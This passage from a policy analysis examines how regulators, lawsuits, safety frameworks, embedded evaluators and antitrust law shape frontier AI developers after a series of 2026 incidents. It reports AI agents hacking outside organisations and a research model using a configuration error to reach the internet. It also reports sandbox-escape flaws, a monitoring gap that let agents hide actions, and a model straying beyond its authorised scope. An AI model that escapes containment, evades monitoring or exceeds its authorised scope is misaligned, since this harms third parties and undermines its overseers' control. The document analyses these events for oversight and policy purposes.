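Governments have opened investigations, but these have led to few penalties so far. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. An unnamed person cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the agency had taken early steps before the Hugging Face attack became public. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reported in early November that the FTC had taken no legal action against either company.

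The FTC mainly protects consumers, while the victims of these hacks were mostly companies and public bodies. The FTC may therefore find it easier to pursue developers for misleading customers about safety than for the hacks themselves.

Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to treating AI agents like people. He argues that the systems were following instructions and that companies should answer for the harm. OpenAI, by contrast, describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". The disagreement matters less for incidents during testing, because the developer built the agent and gave it the task. It will matter more when a customer's agent hacks somebody, since the developer can blame the customer's instructions.

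The Australian government set up a taskforce and a review, and is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. It may also require companies to report AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Dedicated AI safety legislation could follow in 2027.

American states have gone further. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law. The state wants a court order against the company and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The court has not yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according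 to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two entities would owe at most $400,000 in total, less than OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its agents' past behaviour. If the court counts one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement about safety, the maximum is $5 billion. The larger sum would punish OpenAI for what it told consumers, so it would not be proportional to the harm done to outsiders either.

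A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI in September, asking for an order to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a different kind of harm to outsiders, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass shooting at a school. Because the shooter was the user, better service to the user would not have protected the victims.

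### Costs that return anyway

A developer can suffer for harming outsiders even if it loses no customers and no court awards damages. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If this is right, each developer has a commercial reason to avoid accidents and to want its competitors to avoid them too.

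But a shared reputation also means that competitors bear part of the cost of a developer's carelessness. If an accident costs four similar developers $1 billion each, the one responsible loses $1 billion and its competitors lose $3 billion in total. It will therefore take fewer precautions than would be best even for the industry. OpenAI's reply to California encourages the public to see the problem as one that all developers share, which may help OpenAI at its competitors' expense.

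Fear of regulation can influence a company before any law passes. Anthropic told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. But the strength of this threat depends on the government's willingness to act, and President Trump has said he would "only encourage AI" while leaving law enforcement to "rein things in if we have to".

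Business customers may also worry that they will be the next victims. A bank that pays for ChatGPT has websites and databases that a stray agent could attack, and some of the organisations OpenAI notified may have been its customers. The bank might reasonably doubt that a company unable to contain its own agents can make safe ones for others. Employees also put pressure on developers, especially at a company like Anthropic, where many presumably joined because they cared about safety. Anthropic lists difficulty keeping key staff among its business risks, though it would face that risk even without accidents.

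OpenAI's spending is the clearest evidence that some of the cost fell back on the company. The company says its review of past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million if it continued for a year. It also says alignment work now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power, substantially more than before. Hugging Face and Services Australia do not receive this money. Who receives it matters for fairness but not for deterrence, because a developer that expects an accident to cost it $180 million has a reason to prevent one.

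However, OpenAI decides how much to spend on the review and could stop once public attention fades. The review also exposes the company to new complaints, since California is using the number of incidents OpenAI admitted to investigators as evidence against it. A developer that never searched its records would have fewer incidents to admit. Compulsory reporting would not change this unless the law also required developers to search their records.

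## Do developers keep safety commitments when rivals press them?

Most leading developers have made promises about how they will handle dangerous AI models, usually in a safety framework. The race models predict that developers will weaken these promises when keeping them would let a rival get ahead, whereas in a race to the top they would match whichever rival promises most. Since 2023, developers have done some of both.

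### Exceptions for careless rivals

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model with a High level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

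OpenAI justified the exception by saying that the frontier might shift, and did not claim that a rival had already forced it to act. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, and The Decoder noted that it came after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless rival's release adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and OpenAI would add 0.2 points by loosening its safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. But if ten developers reason this way and each adds 0.2 points, together they add as much risk as the careless rival did.

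Anthropic's original framework of September 2023 committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

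Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was the collective action problem in the race models. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had tested its commitment.

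Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's change to its pledge is smaller than the headlines suggested, because the old pledge also had an exception for careless rivals. In the 2023 version, the exception applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI introduced its own exception six months later.

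Anthropic also kept its existing protections but dropped promises about future models, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's parameters. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

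An appendix explains when Anthropic would still hold back:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models, or close to them, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
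| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the case of concern in the race models. Since leads at the frontier are short, this may also be the most common case. The bar for "highly capable" is also high, roughly a model that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

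Promises like the one in the second row can help if several developers make them. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other is, both can be careful without fear of exploitation. But they can also wait for each other indefinitely without breaking their promises. Each needs strong evidence of what the other is doing, and developers keep much of that evidence secret.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, then came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. Competitive pressure does not easily explain why it didn't, since a staffing promise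 would cost little and would not let a rival overtake it.

### How frameworks spread

Anthropic's 2023 framework was the first of its kind, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed after three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after 17. Many borrowed Anthropic's basic design, in which a developer tests for specified dangerous capabilities and ties each to safeguards. California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks for their laws.

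Governments contributed to this apparent race to the top. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) made the same promise but, according to the Future of Life Institute, had not published full frameworks by June 2026.

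Frameworks are also easy to copy. A company can write one in a few months, and its rivals gain little from the delay. The commitments become hard to keep when a model crosses a threshold and the company has to hold it back. Williams and Freund worry that companies which followed Anthropic in making commitments will now follow it in loosening them, without adopting the new reports on overall risk that Anthropic offers in exchange.

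### The halts of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

| What the company did | When | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
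| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning and stopped outside cybersecurity tests | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | The discovery that its models had hacked three organisations |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | From 20 September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | Never released; GPT-6.2 on sale by November | Poor results in internal tests |

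OpenAI's August pause fits its framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had concluded Astra might have reached that level. This may be a case of a developer keeping a promise even though doing so delayed its work. But OpenAI was already under public pressure over the Hugging Face attack, so it might have paused even without a framework. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework.

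The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these flaws let agents escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

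The pause therefore led to real repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when they were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

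OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to a Reuters report that cites the Wall Street Journal. Customers would have objected to that fault too, since a company that asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to change the payroll. The decision is therefore consistent with the view that the market rewards alignment with the user, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that served customers well and endangered others. Customers also had to wait only a few weeks for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company is pacing its development and mentions the pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1.

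Accidents and the companies' own tests triggered all four halts, with governments adding background pressure. Customers played no visible part, though the prospect of their complaints about GPT-6.1 may have had some influence.

### Calls for a slower pace

Staff had more influence on the calls to slow down. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, reports that Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats from AI. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which is the only one that does not depend on rivals.

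Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still releasing models quickly two months after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. By Amar Ujala's count, they together released two new models a week in the six weeks after 7 October, compared with about 0.8 a week earlier in the year. The count includes small models, and the companies had probably trained most of the new ones before September, so it does not show that training sped up.

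### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually sees a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo does such evaluations and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports it, because the model mainly responsible was never for sale.

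Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. No earlier safety promise had spread so quickly, and rivalry between the two companies probably helped. The companies took longer to deliver. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge.

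OpenAI's version is also weaker. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for example, has a team of six for four months. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Another assessor, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work.

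In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less from them, whoever is right about the firings.

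Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, because the first evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has argued against giving this role to firms that do other significant business with the developer.

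The earlier example of an auditor shows why they object. If the auditor stood to lose only its $2 million audit fee, it would pass a dangerous model when the chance of discovery was below 20%. If it also stood to lose $6 million of other work for the same developer, it would pass the model when the chance was below 80%. METR, a nonprofit with no such business, has less to lose by giving a harsh verdict.

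Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. By late November, no developer had publicly promised to stop training if an evaluator told it to.

### Do the halts count against the race models?

In the simplest race models, no developer stops work that its rivals continue. The halts contradict this, but they were short. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for 11 days, it would have fallen behind by only about 0.4 points at the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a gap too small for the index to measure reliably.

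A developer that cares only about money might also choose a short halt. Suppose each day of pausing costs it $20 million in lost advantage, and another escape would cost it $1 billion in lawsuits, investigations and repairs. An 11-day pause costs $220 million, which is worthwhile if it makes an escape at least 22 percentage points less likely. A three-month pause costs $1.8 billion, which is more than the escape would cost. The halts of 2026 fit this calculation, so they are weak evidence that a developer would accept a long delay to protect other people, and better evidence that accidents had become expensive enough to change what developers do.

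More elaborate race models still allow for some restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms near the front hold back if they fear a disaster that would end their own profits, while firms further behind keep racing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both near the front when they paused.

Developers' requests for common rules are consistent with the race models but do not confirm them. A developer that could be careful alone without losing ground would not need its rivals to be bound too, and Anthropic gives almost exactly this reason in its policy. But the same explanation is convenient for any company that wants to drop a burdensome promise, and outsiders cannot easily tell a real constraint from an excuse. Williams and Freund suggest checking whether Anthropic campaigns for strong regulation as hard as its own argument implies it should. When they wrote in early 2026, they thought its efforts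 fell short. Amodei's September essay is a step in that direction, though Anthropic gives up less by calling for coordination than it would by pausing.

Overall, the record supports the race to the top for promises that demand little of developers, since frameworks and pledges spread from one developer to the next. It supports the race models for promises that demand more. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when pausing could have meant losing its place at the frontier, and OpenAI adopted employee-level access only in a reduced form.

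### May rivals agree to slow down?

Developers that cannot pause for long alone could agree to pause together, but American competition law may forbid it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means that good intentions are no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

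A joint pause restricts output, because the developers agree to supply fewer or later models. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

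| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Each developer separately promises the same auditor to pause when told to | Uncertain, because the promises may work like a joint restriction, but developers could argue for the rule of reason |
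| A law requires the pause | None |

The halts of 2026 belong in the first row. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals probably does too, as long as the company makes each decision alone. OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival is legally riskier. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks a court might treat that arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

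An agreed pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason, which weighs effects on competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would make a similar argument.

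Most other safety cooperation carries less legal risk. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) doubts that joint testing or sharing incident reports would break the law, although developers would have to avoid revealing prices or release dates to one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. This fear can deter cooperation even where a court would allow it, because a company has to pay for its defence whether it wins or loses.

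He proposes several remedies:

- *Allow safety pauses in joint research.* A 1993 law already protects many joint research ventures from *per se* treatment and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, are limited in time and are open to review.
- *Protect the sharing of safety information.* A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching competition law. Congress could do the same for dangers from frontier models.
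- *Issue new guidelines.* In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They could publish new ones that say which safety work is allowed. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.
- *Ask first.* Developers can already ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan.

Guidelines would be quicker than legislation because Congress is often deadlocked. But they would protect developers less, since states and private companies could still sue, and a new administration could withdraw the guidelines.

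Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a joint pause in releases. Zhu found that new models lowered prices by 40% a year. If that rate continued and every leading developer stopped releasing models for three months, buyers would end up paying about 14% more than they otherwise would have. The developers would face less pressure to cut prices. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the developers had paused to repair a dangerous flaw or to protect profits, so Felstead wants any exception to have a specific trigger and a time limit.

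His remedies would also let developers agree to a pause without requiring them to. xAI, DeepSeek or a newcomer could decline and use the pause to catch up, which would leave the others little reason to keep the agreement. A law requiring the pause would bind every developer in its jurisdiction and raise no antitrust problem, but an American law could not bind a Chinese developer.
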